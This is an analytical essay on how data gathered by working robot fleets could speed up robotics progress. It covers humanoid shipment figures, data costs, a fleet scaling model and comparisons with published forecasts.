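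Robots have an advantage over cars because, as Levine points out, many of their mistakes are easy to fix. At Waymo's current rate, a car drives about 1.5 million miles between injury crashes, which at 20 miles an hour is 75,000 hours. A robot that folds a towel a minute with 99 per cent success makes a mistake about every hour and 40 minutes, and DYNA's commercial clients accept roughly that quality. When the robot makes a mistake, somebody refolds the towel. A company can therefore start using such a robot, and collecting data from it, at a level of reliability that would keep a car off the road.

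This applies only to jobs in which failure does little harm. A robot that carries boiling water past a child or lifts an elderly person out of bed could injure someone, and its maker would face the same pressure from regulators that Musk describes. The experience with self-driving cars suggests that such jobs will come late, and that companies will first offer them in limited settings. Towel folding, parcel sorting and similar work can start much earlier, but it gives robots little practice at the dangerous jobs.

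The blog post uses the history of self-driving cars to test forecasts about robots. It argues that anyone who doubts a new company could solve driving in three years, starting now with today's AI, should also doubt that general-purpose robots will arrive in three. Its own forecast for full autonomy in the home is five to ten years. The comparison is reasonable for a robot that must work safely in any home without supervision. It is much less useful for predicting when robots will be good enough for a laundry or a warehouse, where they can learn on the job while people deal with the mistakes.

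## How fast working fleets and their useful data can grow

A robot contributes to fleet learning only if it does varied work, records it and sends the recordings to a developer that trains on them. Manufacturers have shipped tens of thousands of humanoids since the start of 2025, but most of them dance, greet visitors or sit in laboratories.

### How many robots are at work

Analysts disagree about how many humanoid robots have shipped. For 2025, the consultancy Omdia estimates about 13,000 worldwide, while IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) estimates more than 18,000. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two worldwide counts, 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the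 head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Unitree objects that its rival AGIBOT counts robots with a human-like torso on wheels as humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). For fleet learning, the arms matter more than the legs, and the robots AGIBOT has placed on production lines are its wheeled G series.

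The table's 2025 figures are Omdia's, as reported in Fakti's *The worlds best-selling Chinese robots* (2026). The 2026 figures come from Counterpoint Research (2026) and, for the third quarter, from IT之家's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), which reports Counterpoint's count. Some entries are estimates based on market shares.

| Maker | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 | Main uses |
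|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT | 5,168 | 9,700 | about 4,600 | Shows, guiding visitors, some factory lines |
| Unitree | 4,200 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 | Research, education, shows |
| UBTECH | 1,000 | about 970 | about 3,200 | Car and electronics factories, reception desks |
| Galbot | 400 or fewer | over 1,100 | about 800 | Pharmacies and shops, some factories |
| Leju | 500 | 650 | under 800 | Data-collection centres, some factories |
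| All makers | about 13,000 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 | |

American makers are far behind. Figure, Agility Robotics and Tesla each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025, according to Omdia's figures in CGTN (2026). Counterpoint credits Tesla with almost 800 robots, nearly 5 per cent of a larger total, in Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). Counterpoint may be counting robots that Tesla built for its own use.

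Counterpoint also divides the shipments of early 2026 by use. Entertainment took 33.6 per cent, data production and research 27 per cent, guiding visitors 19 per cent, manufacturing 12.8 per cent and logistics 4.9 per cent. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that a rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent. The two estimates may be compatible, because everything in Counterpoint's list except data production and research adds up to 70.3 per cent. Smart Analytics Global may simply be counting robots hired for entertainment as commercial.

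About 3,900 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses, according to Counterpoint. IDC says more than 85 per cent of the 2025 deployments were for performance, education, data collection and guided tours. Together these figures suggest that factories and warehouses have received fewer than 10,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, and Counterpoint still describes their use there as proof of concept. Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) that carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots".

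The IFR's own count for 2025 is about 7,000 full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 centimetres. Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026) cites the federation as saying that these robots are for commercial work beyond research and entertainment, but that humanoids often need teleoperation. Bieller adds that many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data. None of these counts shows how many humanoids do paid work on their own.

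About 5,900 of the robots shipped in early 2026 went to data production and research, more than went to factories and warehouses. Humanoids that developers buy to collect data may therefore now supply more useful recordings than humanoids doing commercial work. If so, investors and governments are paying for most of the data, whereas a data flywheel depends on customers paying for it.

Galbot comes closest to the flywheel that Levine and Hausman describe. Its robots now do everyday work in pharmacies it runs with the delivery company Meituan, and it uses data from real sales to improve its model. A shop has thousands of products, changes its stock often and stays open all day, so working there exposes failures that laboratory tests miss.

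Conventional industrial robots are far more numerous, rising from 4.66 million in 2024 to 5 million in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most of them yield little useful data, for the reasons Goldberg gives. A typical welding arm also replays positions that an engineer programmed, often without a camera, so its recordings would not show how to respond to what a robot sees. Consumers bought about 34 million household and other service robots in 2025, but a robot would not learn to use its hands from a vacuum cleaner's recordings.

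New industrial arms could still become an important source of data. The federation expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026, more than ten times Counterpoint's forecast for humanoids. If one in 50 new arms had cameras and ran a learned policy, that would add about 13,000 robots a year, more than all the humanoids that have gone to factories and warehouses so far.

### Prices, investment and production plans

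Falling prices have helped sales. The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) to 166,400 yuan, according to Hindustan Times. Some of that drop probably reflects a shift towards the company's small G1 model. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global expects the industry to sell about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 for $1.6 billion, which implies an average price of about $27,000.

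At that price, buying the robot may no longer be the main cost of using it. If it lasts for 9,000 hours of work, the purchase costs $3 an hour, much less than the wages of a person who supervises it. Further price cuts would then increase deployment less than a policy that needs less supervision.

Investment has grown faster than income. *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that venture capital firms had put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups by the end of November 2026, more than twice the record they set in 2025. That is about seven times the revenue Smart Analytics Global expects the industry to earn this year. The money lets companies build robots before customers need them, but investors could stop providing it if paid work doesn't follow. Unitree's shares have already fallen by more than half from the peak they reached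 after the company went public in August. *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 56 per cent in the first nine months of the year, while profit excluding one-off items fell 19 per cent.

Chinese makers have raised production quickly. AGIBOT built its 5,000th robot in December 2025 (Gasgoo, *AGIBOT tops the global humanoid robot shipments ranking*, 2026) and had built 20,000 by September 2026 (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). Counterpoint's shipment figures roughly match that increase, so AGIBOT does not seem to be building up a stock of unsold robots.

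Plans for factory robots are further from being met. UBTECH has raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory model, to 5,000 units. But it shipped only about 4,100 humanoids of all kinds in the first nine months, and much of the recent growth came from a new lifelike model for reception desks and exhibitions. Tesla planned to start mass production of its third-generation Optimus in 2026 but was not in Counterpoint's top five in either period, so it shipped fewer than 650 robots in the first half and fewer than 800 in the third quarter. Hexagon, a Swedish technology group, has a plan with the German parts maker Schaeffler that could eventually reach 1,000 robots. Koetsier (2026), in *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory*, describes it as a move beyond today's pilots.

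Forecasts of total shipments have been both too low and too high. In July 2024, Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* predicted 38,000 shipments in 2030, but the industry passed that level in the first nine months of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. Bank of America's estimate of 90,000 for 2026 now looks much too high, because makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter to reach it.

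Forecasts of what the robots will do have fared worse. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* projected that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of new humanoids in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics together took 18 per cent.

IDC forecasts 510,000 robot shipments in 2030, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 in China alone, excluding robots that makers keep for themselves, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Suppose shipments rise from 50,000 in 2026 to 500,000 in 2030, or 78 per cent a year. If few robots wear out, the total number in the world would grow from about 66,000 to 1.1 million, roughly doubling each year. At that growth rate, accumulated data can keep a policy improving steadily, provided the new robots also do new kinds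 of work.

### What an hour of data costs

An hour of teleoperated data, including the robot and the operator, cost about $340 in early 2024 and $118 by March 2026, according to Silicon Valley Robotics Center figures published in Tech Times. Goldberg's 876 million hours would therefore cost about $103 billion, nearly nine times this year's venture investment in humanoids. The price would have to fall much further before a company could collect that much data with paid operators. Goldberg also notes that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data, so the cost rises in proportion to the amount of data.

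Preparing a robot for a customer costs more than the hourly rate suggests. Tech Times estimates that a typical pilot uses 300 to 1,200 demonstrations and has a data budget of $50,000 to $150,000. That is well over $100 per demonstration, although many last only a few minutes. Planning, failed recordings and checking presumably account for much of the difference.

Recording people costs less. Asimov, a San Francisco start-up, sends cleaners wearing sensors to tidy customers' homes. The first three hours are free, and later visits start at $10 an hour. The discount suggests that a home's first recordings are worth more to Asimov than later ones, though free trials are also ordinary marketing.

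A simple formula shows when a working robot's data would have the negative cost that Hausman describes. The net cost of an hour of data is

c = r + w / k − p,

where r is the hourly cost of the robot and its upkeep, w is a supervisor's hourly pay, k is the number of robots each supervisor watches, and p is what the customer pays. Suppose r is $5, w is $30 and p is $10. With one supervisor for each robot, an hour of data costs $25, already much less than teleoperation. With five robots per supervisor it costs $1, and with more than six the company makes money.

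The result depends heavily on what customers will pay. Tau Robotics, a rival of Asimov, charges $60 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid. At that price, under the same assumptions, the data would be free even with a supervisor for every robot. But Tau's early customers may be paying partly for the novelty, and a company whose robots clean slowly would have to charge less per hour to compete with human cleaners.

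### From robot-hours to effective hours

A Californian robotics executive told Hindustan Times that 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube gains new video. The amount that teaches the policy something new would be much smaller. If N robots each work h hours a day, the fleet gains

E = N × h × u × l × v

effective hours a day, where u is the share of working hours that the company records and uploads, l is the share of those that it labels, and v is the share of the labelled hours that is new to the policy.

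Robot companies rarely publish these shares, so the ones in the table are assumptions. The last column gives the nearest evidence from real fleets.

| Stage | Assumption | Hours left per day | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robots around the clock | | 240,000 | |
| Working | 8 hours a day | 80,000 | Ambi's parcel sorters probably averaged under four |
| Recorded and uploaded | 25 per cent | 20,000 | Phone packing produced about 35 gigabytes an hour |
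| Labelled | 50 per cent | 10,000 | People marked every phone-packing attempt by hand |
| New to the policy | 10 per cent | 1,000 | Lin and colleagues needed about an eighth of their demonstrations |

Only one working hour in 80 becomes an effective hour, so an effective hour costs $80 if each working hour costs the company a net $1, and $2,000 if each costs $25. Teleoperation at $118 an hour would cost $236 per effective hour if half the data were new. Working robots are therefore a cheap source of new data only when they need little supervision or customers pay a high price.

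Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them adds as much data as buying another 10,000 robots. Better selection could add even more. In the example, 8,000 of the 80,000 working hours contain something new, but the company uploads a quarter of all hours at random and so loses most of the new ones. If software on the robots could identify three-quarters of the new hours and include them in an upload of the same size, the 20,000 uploaded hours would contain 6,000 new ones. Labelling half would leave 3,000 effective hours a day, three times as many as before from the same fleet.

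### People, networks and wear

Robots doing paid work don't need the resets that slowed the phone-packing fleet, because the next phone is already coming down the line. A person or an automated check still has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. If 10,000 robots each made attempts as often as the 96 phone-packing robots did, they would finish about 2,500 a minute. At ten seconds per attempt, judging them all would keep more than 400 people busy. A barcode scan can confirm that a parcel reached the right bin, but no equally simple check can confirm that a kitchen is clean.

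Network speed limits how much data a company can collect from its robots. A robot that records 35 gigabytes an hour produces 280 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, which would take more than six hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. A hundred such robots at one site would need 62 hours to send a day's data over a one-gigabit line. According to TechRadar's *When one robot learns, every robot knows if they can communicate* (2026), the fastest way to move large amounts of data off a machine is still to carry a hard drive. Its author runs a company that sells wireless optical links of up to 20 gigabits a second, which would cut the 62 hours to about three. Compressing the video would also help, but it could lose detail.

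Storage would fill quickly too. IDC estimated in April that China had accumulated tens of thousands of hours of robot data, totaling nearly a petabyte. At the phone packers' rate, the 10,000 robots would record almost three times as much in one day.

Even with perfect network connections, repetition limits how much useful data a fleet can collect. The warehouse company Dexory, which sells its robots' data as well as the robots, argues that repetitive recordings are the useful ones. Its robots scan racks to track where pallets are, and only repeated scans can show how a warehouse changes. This is a good argument for collecting repetitive data about a particular building, but not for training a policy on more recordings of a carton it can already pick up.

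Hardware wears out as well. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends. A wire that bends 20 times a minute for 20 hours a day would reach that limit in a little over two years. Wear can also make recordings less useful, since a policy trained on data from robots with loose joints and worn grippers may move a new robot slightly wrongly. Once a fleet stops growing, all of its maker's production goes to replacing worn-out robots. If robots last three years, a factory that builds 50,000 a year can sustain at most 150,000 at work.

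### Customers' privacy and rival fleets

Homes offer the most varied work, but people are least likely to accept cameras there. In March 2026, the American delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays couriers to film themselves doing chores. Tech Times reports that DoorDash does not offer the app in California, Colorado, New York City or Seattle, which have stricter privacy laws. It also reports that DoorDash has not published how long it keeps the recordings or what rights couriers retain. A household robot would record for longer than a courier does, and would also film children and guests who had not agreed to be recorded.

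Factory owners have trade secrets to protect, but they may also have more to gain from sharing, since a better robot saves them labour. Hexagon collects training data while its robots work and emphasises data from each customer's own factory. If a robot needs such data to do its job, customers have a reason to allow recording, but the data may be less useful to other factories.

Competition divides the data further. China alone has more than 140 humanoid makers, and the world's largest, AGIBOT, had 29 per cent of shipments in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose every robot produced equally useful data and failure rates fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.276, the average that Sartor and Thompson found. AGIBOT's failure rate would then be about 1.4 times what the whole industry could achieve by pooling its data. For a company with 1 per cent of the robots, it would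 be about 3.6 times the pooled rate. Pooling would therefore help small makers a lot but the largest ones only a little.

Public money could create some shared data. By January 2026, the Chinese government had funded 40 robot training centres, where people repeat tasks such as folding clothes hundreds of times a day. If the centres gave every robot maker access to their data, they would reduce AGIBOT's advantage, though the data would still come from staged rooms and paid operators.

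### Testing updates before release

An update can improve the average success rate and still introduce a dangerous mistake. Suppose an update makes a robot drop something heavy once every 1,000 hours. Ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would have about 80 accidents on the first day. If the company first sent the update to 1 per cent of the fleet, it would expect about one that day.

Robots that share a policy can also make the same mistake at the same time. If a supplier changes the colour of a box and the new version of the policy no longer recognises it, every robot that handles the box may fail on the same morning. Human packers would make different mistakes, and some would make none. A company therefore needs to keep the previous version ready and have a safe way to stop robots that may be holding something.

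Testing for rare failures takes many hours. If serious failures happen at a rate of q per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is about e^(−qn), which falls to 5 per cent when n = 3/q. A company therefore needs about 30,000 hours without a failure to be reasonably confident that a version fails less than once in 10,000 hours. A hundred robots working eight hours a day would take more than five weeks, and 1,000 robots would take about four days. Simulated trials and old recordings can catch some faults sooner. AGIBOT's research fleet sends out new policies within seconds, but a company that must test each version this way cannot, so careful testing slows the learning loop.

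Legal rules on software updates are more developed for cars than for robots. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which the European Union and Japan apply, requires carmakers to have an approved process for managing them. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which covers robots, applies from 20 January 2027. Under that regulation, a software change after sale can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a hazard that needs new protective measures. Whoever makes the change must then take on the manufacturer's duties, including a new safety assessment.

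The regulation also requires an outside assessment when a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person comes close. Robot makers can reduce this burden by leaving the safety function to separate, fixed software and letting only the policy learn. That works well for a fixed arm, which can stop safely where it is. But a two-legged robot may fall over if it loses power, and the IFR lists safety standards among the remaining obstacles for humanoids.

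### What changes as a fleet grows

A larger fleet makes several of these problems easier. It completes safety tests sooner, spreads the cost of engineers and labelling software over more robots, and gives the company enough examples to train a model that labels attempts automatically. But each extra robot is more likely to repeat what another has already done, busy depots need faster connections, and a faulty update can do more damage.

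Suppose the example fleet grows from 10,000 robots to 100,000, all in warehouses. Automatic labelling raises the labelled share from 50 to 80 per cent, but the share of experience that is new falls from 10 to 3 per cent. The fleet would gain 4,800 effective hours a day, less than five times as many as before, even though it has ten times as many robots.

If the company put the 100,000 robots in homes instead, privacy concerns might cut the share of recordings it could upload from 25 to 10 per cent, while the variety of homes might raise the share of new experience to 20 per cent. With the same labelling, the fleet would gain 12,800 effective hours a day, more than two and a half times as many as in warehouses. But the robots would first have to be useful enough for families to want them.

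## How shared learning changes a forecast of robotics progress

A forecaster can use a small model to get a date from the number of working robots. The model combines the fleet's effective hours with the scaling law for failures to estimate how long a growing fleet would need to make one policy reliable at work it already attempts.

### A model of a growing fleet

Every input in this table is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company.

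| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Robots in the first year | 10,000 |
| Hours each robot works in a year | 4,000 (about 11 a day) |
| Share of those hours that are effective | 10 per cent |
| Effective hours the developer already holds | 1 million |
| Failure rate at the start | 10 per cent |
| Target failure rate | 1 per cent |

The fleet gains 10,000 × 4,000 × 0.1 = 4 million effective hours in its first year. This starting point is generous because all 10,000 robots send their recordings to one developer, while factories and warehouses have probably received fewer than 10,000 humanoids from all makers combined since the start of 2025.

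If the fleet's yearly hours grow by a factor of g, then after t years the developer holds

D(t) = 1 + 4 × (gᵗ − 1) / (g − 1)

million effective hours. For a fleet that doesn't grow, the total is 1 + 4t. A tenfold cut in failures takes 10^(1/α) times the starting data, so the forecaster sets D(t) equal to that amount and solves for t.

| Growth of the fleet | Years if α is 0.3 | Years if α is 0.5 |
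|---|---|---|
| None | 538 | 25 |
| 30 per cent a year | 19.4 | 8.1 |
| Doubling every year | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Quadrupling every year | 5.3 | 3.1 |

If the data gathered each year doubles and α is 0.3, the tenfold cut needs 10^(1/0.3), or about 2,154, times the starting data. The developer has 1 million hours, so it needs another 2,153 million. The fleet gathers 4 million in the first year, 8 million in the second and 16 million in the third, for a total of 4 × (2ᵗ − 1) million after t years. Setting this total equal to 2,153 million gives 2ᵗ ≈ 539, so t is about 9.1 years. After nine years, the fleet has gathered 2,044 million hours, just short of the target.

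The fleet reaches that point two years sooner than if the total data doubled every year, because it multiplies the total by five in its first year.

### Which inputs move the date

Fleet growth affects the forecast most. With a fleet of fixed size, the forecast depends almost entirely on α and ranges from 25 years to more than five centuries. Doubling the fleet every year narrows that range to between about five and nine years. A forecaster who knows that shared learning works can therefore say little about the date without some idea of how fast the fleet will grow.

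The next table starts from yearly doubling and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the doubling fleet | Years if α is 0.3 | Years if α is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 9.1 | 4.7 |
| Only 1 per cent of hours are effective | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| The fleet stays flat for five years, then doubles every year | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| Doubling takes two years | 15.6 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 per cent of attempts fail however much data there is | 12.2 | 6.5 |

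As with Goldberg's data gap, a tenfold error adds only a few years to the forecast if the fleet doubles every year. Cutting the effective share from 10 to 1 per cent adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, years. For a fleet of fixed size, the same cut would raise the time needed from 538 years to about 5,400 if α is 0.3. The 1 per cent case is also more realistic, since only one working hour in 80 was effective in the previous section's example of 10,000 robots.

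The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much time sharing saves. Suppose the 10,000 robots belonged to ten developers who kept their recordings to themselves. Each would gain a tenth as many hours a year as the pooled fleet and, if each started with the same million hours, would reach the target about 3.3 years later. Pooling would save a similar amount of time for fleets of any size, as long as the fleets kept doubling and the pooled data was as useful as each developer's own.

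A late start causes a longer delay. If the fleet stays the same size for five years before it starts doubling, those years add only 20 million hours of experience. That is less than 1 per cent of what the developer needs if α is 0.3, so the date slips by almost the full five years. A fleet that doubles each year gathers about half of all its data in the most recent year, so early experience makes up little of the final total. The year in which doubling begins therefore affects the forecast more than the size of the fleet before then.

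For a given failure rate, the forecast is longer if the developer already holds more data. If the developer started with 10 million effective hours and still had a 10 per cent failure rate, the doubling fleet would need 12.4 years instead of 9.1. The policy would have learned less from each hour so far, and the developer would have to multiply a larger starting stock by 2,154. Two forecasters who agree about everything else can therefore disagree by three years if only one of them counts pretraining data.

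Some of these results also require implausibly large fleets. If α is 0.3, the doubling fleet would average about 5 million robots in its tenth year, and the quadrupling fleet about 10 million in its sixth. All of these robots would have to supply data to one developer.

### What the model leaves out

In this model the fleet grows regardless of how good the policy is, but in a data flywheel growth depends on the policy's quality. Suppose α is 0.3 and customers buy no more robots until the failure rate falls to 5 per cent. The original 10,000 robots would take about 2.3 years to reach that rate, and doubling could then begin. If customers held out for 2.5 per cent, the wait would be 25 years. A modest difference in the failure rate customers will accept can therefore make the chicken-and-egg problem much more serious.

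Other sources of data could shorten that wait. If recordings of people gave the developer another 100 million effective hours at the start, the failure rate would drop from 10 to 2.5 per cent. A fleet that was already going to double every year would reach its target less than a month sooner, since nearly all the data arrives at the end. But if customers were waiting for the failure rate to reach 2.5 per cent, the recordings would save about 25 years. Human video and simulation may therefore matter most for getting fleets started, even if working robots later produce far more data.

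Better training methods could make fleet growth less important. Suppose researchers got twice as much from every recording each year, including old ones. If α is 0.3, a fleet of fixed size would then reach the target in about 6.3 years and a doubling fleet in 4.6, so growth would save less than two years. Nobody has shown that robot learning improves this steadily, but a forecaster who expects rapid progress in methods should give less weight to the number of robots.

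Failures that more data cannot fix put a floor under the failure rate, which lengthens the forecast. If half a per cent of attempts fail because of weak grippers or missing touch sensors, the doubling fleet needs three more years to reach the target when α is 0.3. If the floor is 1 per cent, the fleet cannot reach the target with any amount of data, and the developer has to change the robot.

The model's largest omission is the variety of work robots would do, since it uses one failure rate for one kind of work. At Sartor and Thompson's average exponent for unfamiliar situations, 0.155, a fleet that doubled every year would take 19.4 years to reach the target failure rate, and by then it would contain over 5 billion robots. Growth would probably stop long before then, so a forecast of broad competence within ten years has to assume better transfer, better methods or a different source of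 data.

### How fast robot numbers could grow

Some of the fastest published growth rates come from Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, which considers how quickly manufacturers could build robots once robots can do many physical jobs. Todd starts with the world's car factories, which make about 90 million vehicles a year at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If half that capacity went into 80-kilogram robots, it would produce close to a billion a year. Todd thinks the conversion might take less than five years, since car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years in the Second World War.

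He expects growth to take much longer without converted factories. If production doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years. He notes that Tesla achieved that growth rate in cars in many individual years, while even large companies have sustained about 30 per cent a year.

Falling costs would create demand. If each doubling of production cuts the price by 20 per cent, as it did for solar panels, a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. If that robot worked around the clock for three years, it would cost about 40 cents an hour before maintenance, electricity and computing.

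In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI looked at parts as well as factories and reached much lower estimates. They suppose that a leap in ability causes a huge rise in demand at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well.

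The tightest constraint they found is the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with force. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, and current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if humanoids used every suitable reducer. New factories typically take 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Todd acknowledges that some component might hold production back, but his estimate by weight does not include such a limit.

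Denain and Rivière estimated how much urgency can speed up production by comparing growth before and after sudden rises in demand, such as for American tanks and synthetic rubber in the Second World War and for artillery shells after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. They estimate that about 16,000 humanoids were produced in 2025 and that production is doubling every six months, but warn that this pace is probably anomalous because buyers mostly want the robots for research or marketing. Production of robot arms, a mature industry, doubles about every eight years.

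A forecaster can't put these growth rates directly into the model, because they describe growth after the breakthrough that the forecast is supposed to predict. Todd assumes that the robots' abilities have already advanced enough, and Denain and Rivière start their boom with a leap in capability. Both analyses also mostly set aside the possibility that robots speed up their own improvement by gathering training data. Before robots become broadly useful, their numbers can grow only as fast as narrow jobs, research budgets and investors allow.

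Robots that work well do not always spread quickly. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one participant describes a company whose delivery robots worked "totally fine" but were still not everywhere six years later. The suggested reasons are the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the people needed to maintain them, and thin profit margins. A household or warehouse fleet could face all of these problems, and might then grow at closer to 30 per cent a year than double every year.

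Forecasts over longer periods also tend to imply slower growth. Bank of America, which has a commercial interest in the industry, projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, according to Fortune (2026). To get there from roughly 66,000 today, the number of humanoids would have to double about every 2.2 years. At that pace, the illustrative fleet would need about 17 years if α is 0.3. The model's earlier dates therefore require faster growth than even this forecast of billions of robots implies.

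At the other extreme, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up?* guesses that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of artificial superintelligence. Fleet learning would then hardly affect the date, because other AI progress would already have solved most of the problem.

### What published forecasts assume about robot data

Few forecasts of robot ability explicitly mention fleet data. The table covers estimates from the forecasting platform Metaculus, the scenario *Android Dreams* (2025), the assessment *Data* by the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), and two company founders. Gao Yang of the Chinese firm Spirit AI gave his dates to Reuters in an interview that Antena 3 relayed, and Alex Gajewski of the Californian laboratory Pantograph spoke to Hindustan Times.

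| Forecaster | Forecast | Role of data from working robots | Commercial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2026 | Robots assemble IKEA furniture in November 2029, a personal computer in February 2030 and a small house in August 2032 | None stated | None as a group |
| Gao Yang | A breakthrough like GPT-3 around mid-2027, robots in homes about eight years later | Too little data at present; paid collectors supply much of it | Yes, co-founder of Spirit AI |
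| Alex Gajewski | A robot that assembles its own siblings by about late 2028 | Not the main driver; he relies on better AI models | Yes, co-founder of Pantograph |
| *Android Dreams* | A leading company has over 100,000 robots by 2030; general-purpose robots come after 2031 | Improves familiar tasks but doesn't bring generality | Author formerly at Tesla and DYNA |
| GESDA | Data still the main bottleneck in five years, a virtuous circle in ten, no serious shortage in 25 | Essential from about the tenth year | None apparent |

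Gao's two dates are consistent only if a laboratory breakthrough is very different from a useful household robot. He says Spirit AI's robots succeed 90 per cent of the time at simple tasks in structured, living-room-like settings, but still struggle to unscrew a bottle cap or do unfamiliar tasks. He expects robots to be used first in factories, then in simple commercial services, then in homes.

Current deployment may contribute little of the data Gao's company collects. The company has a few dozen robots at the retailer JD.com and the battery maker CATL, and about 1,000 contractors who record themselves with wearable equipment in homes and on production lines. If 50 robots worked 4,000 hours a year and each contractor recorded for 2,000, the contractors would produce ten times as many hours as the robots. Gao therefore forecasts a breakthrough that the company expects to reach mainly without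 a flywheel. Levine also hopes for a household robot much sooner, around 2030, but he relies far more on early deployment.

*Android Dreams* describes in the most detail what fleets can and cannot do. In its scenario, an American company deploys cheap robots to sort packages and fold towels. With experience, the robots go from 80 to 95 per cent of human speed, but every new job still takes months of data collection. A rival then trains humanoids on video of people at work. Both companies' robots improve through deployment, but neither fleet can do unfamiliar work without new training.

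In *Android Dreams*, an AI laboratory solves long-term memory in 2029, but general ability has to wait until the 2030s, when the laboratory also learns to train robots on ordinary video. A large and varied data flywheel forms only after that. If *Android Dreams* is right about this order, a tenfold larger fleet in 2029 would make towel folding more reliable but would barely change the date of broad competence. The scenario's weak point is that it assumes the breakthrough instead of deriving it from a trend.

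GESDA's timetable closely resembles the model with a delayed start. In it, robots are too few at first to solve the data shortage, but after ten years their growing numbers speed up progress, which leads to more deployment. GESDA also expects training to need less data, so fleets do not have to make up the whole shortage themselves. Its horizons are round numbers and are better read as an order of events than as dates.

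Gajewski's forecast is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus estimates. Assembling a robot is presumably at least as difficult as assembling a personal computer, but he expects it more than a year before the Metaculus estimate for computer assembly. He may be thinking of a demonstration in his own laboratory, while the Metaculus question concerns robots on sale. His commercial stake is another reason to treat his forecast with caution.

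The Metaculus groups are small, with 32 forecasters on furniture, 23 on computers and 16 on houses. Their estimates can also move quickly. In June 2026, the Metaculus estimate for computer assembly was August 2030, and about four months later it was six months earlier. Among their reasons to expect computer assembly sooner, forecasters listed new models from Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind and the standard shapes of computer parts, but they did not mention larger fleets.

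The two estimates closest to a forecast of broad competence in household robots date from late 2025, before the 2026 results from Figure and Generalist. In October, the Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. In December, traders on the play-money market Manifold gave a 49 per cent chance that a reliable and general household robot would be developed before January 1st, 2030. That implies a median around the start of 2030, more than two years earlier than the Metaculus date.

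In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45 per cent the previous October. They cited shared collections of recorded movements as a reason for optimism and the continuing need for teleoperation as a reason for doubt. But many robots already cost less than $20,000, and a robot could meet the condition by learning a few simple tasks badly, so the rise is better evidence of cheaper hardware than of robots nearing competence.

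In October 2025, forecasters on another Metaculus question predicted total sales of 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Makers have shipped only tens of thousands of humanoids so far, mostly for other purposes, so sales would have to grow extremely fast. If they did, the fleet would be large enough to test whether experience in homes makes robots more broadly capable.

General AI forecasts are a poor substitute for any of these. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century. But the survey defines general intelligence by performance in mainly non-physical occupations, so the date could be right even if robots became competent much earlier or later.

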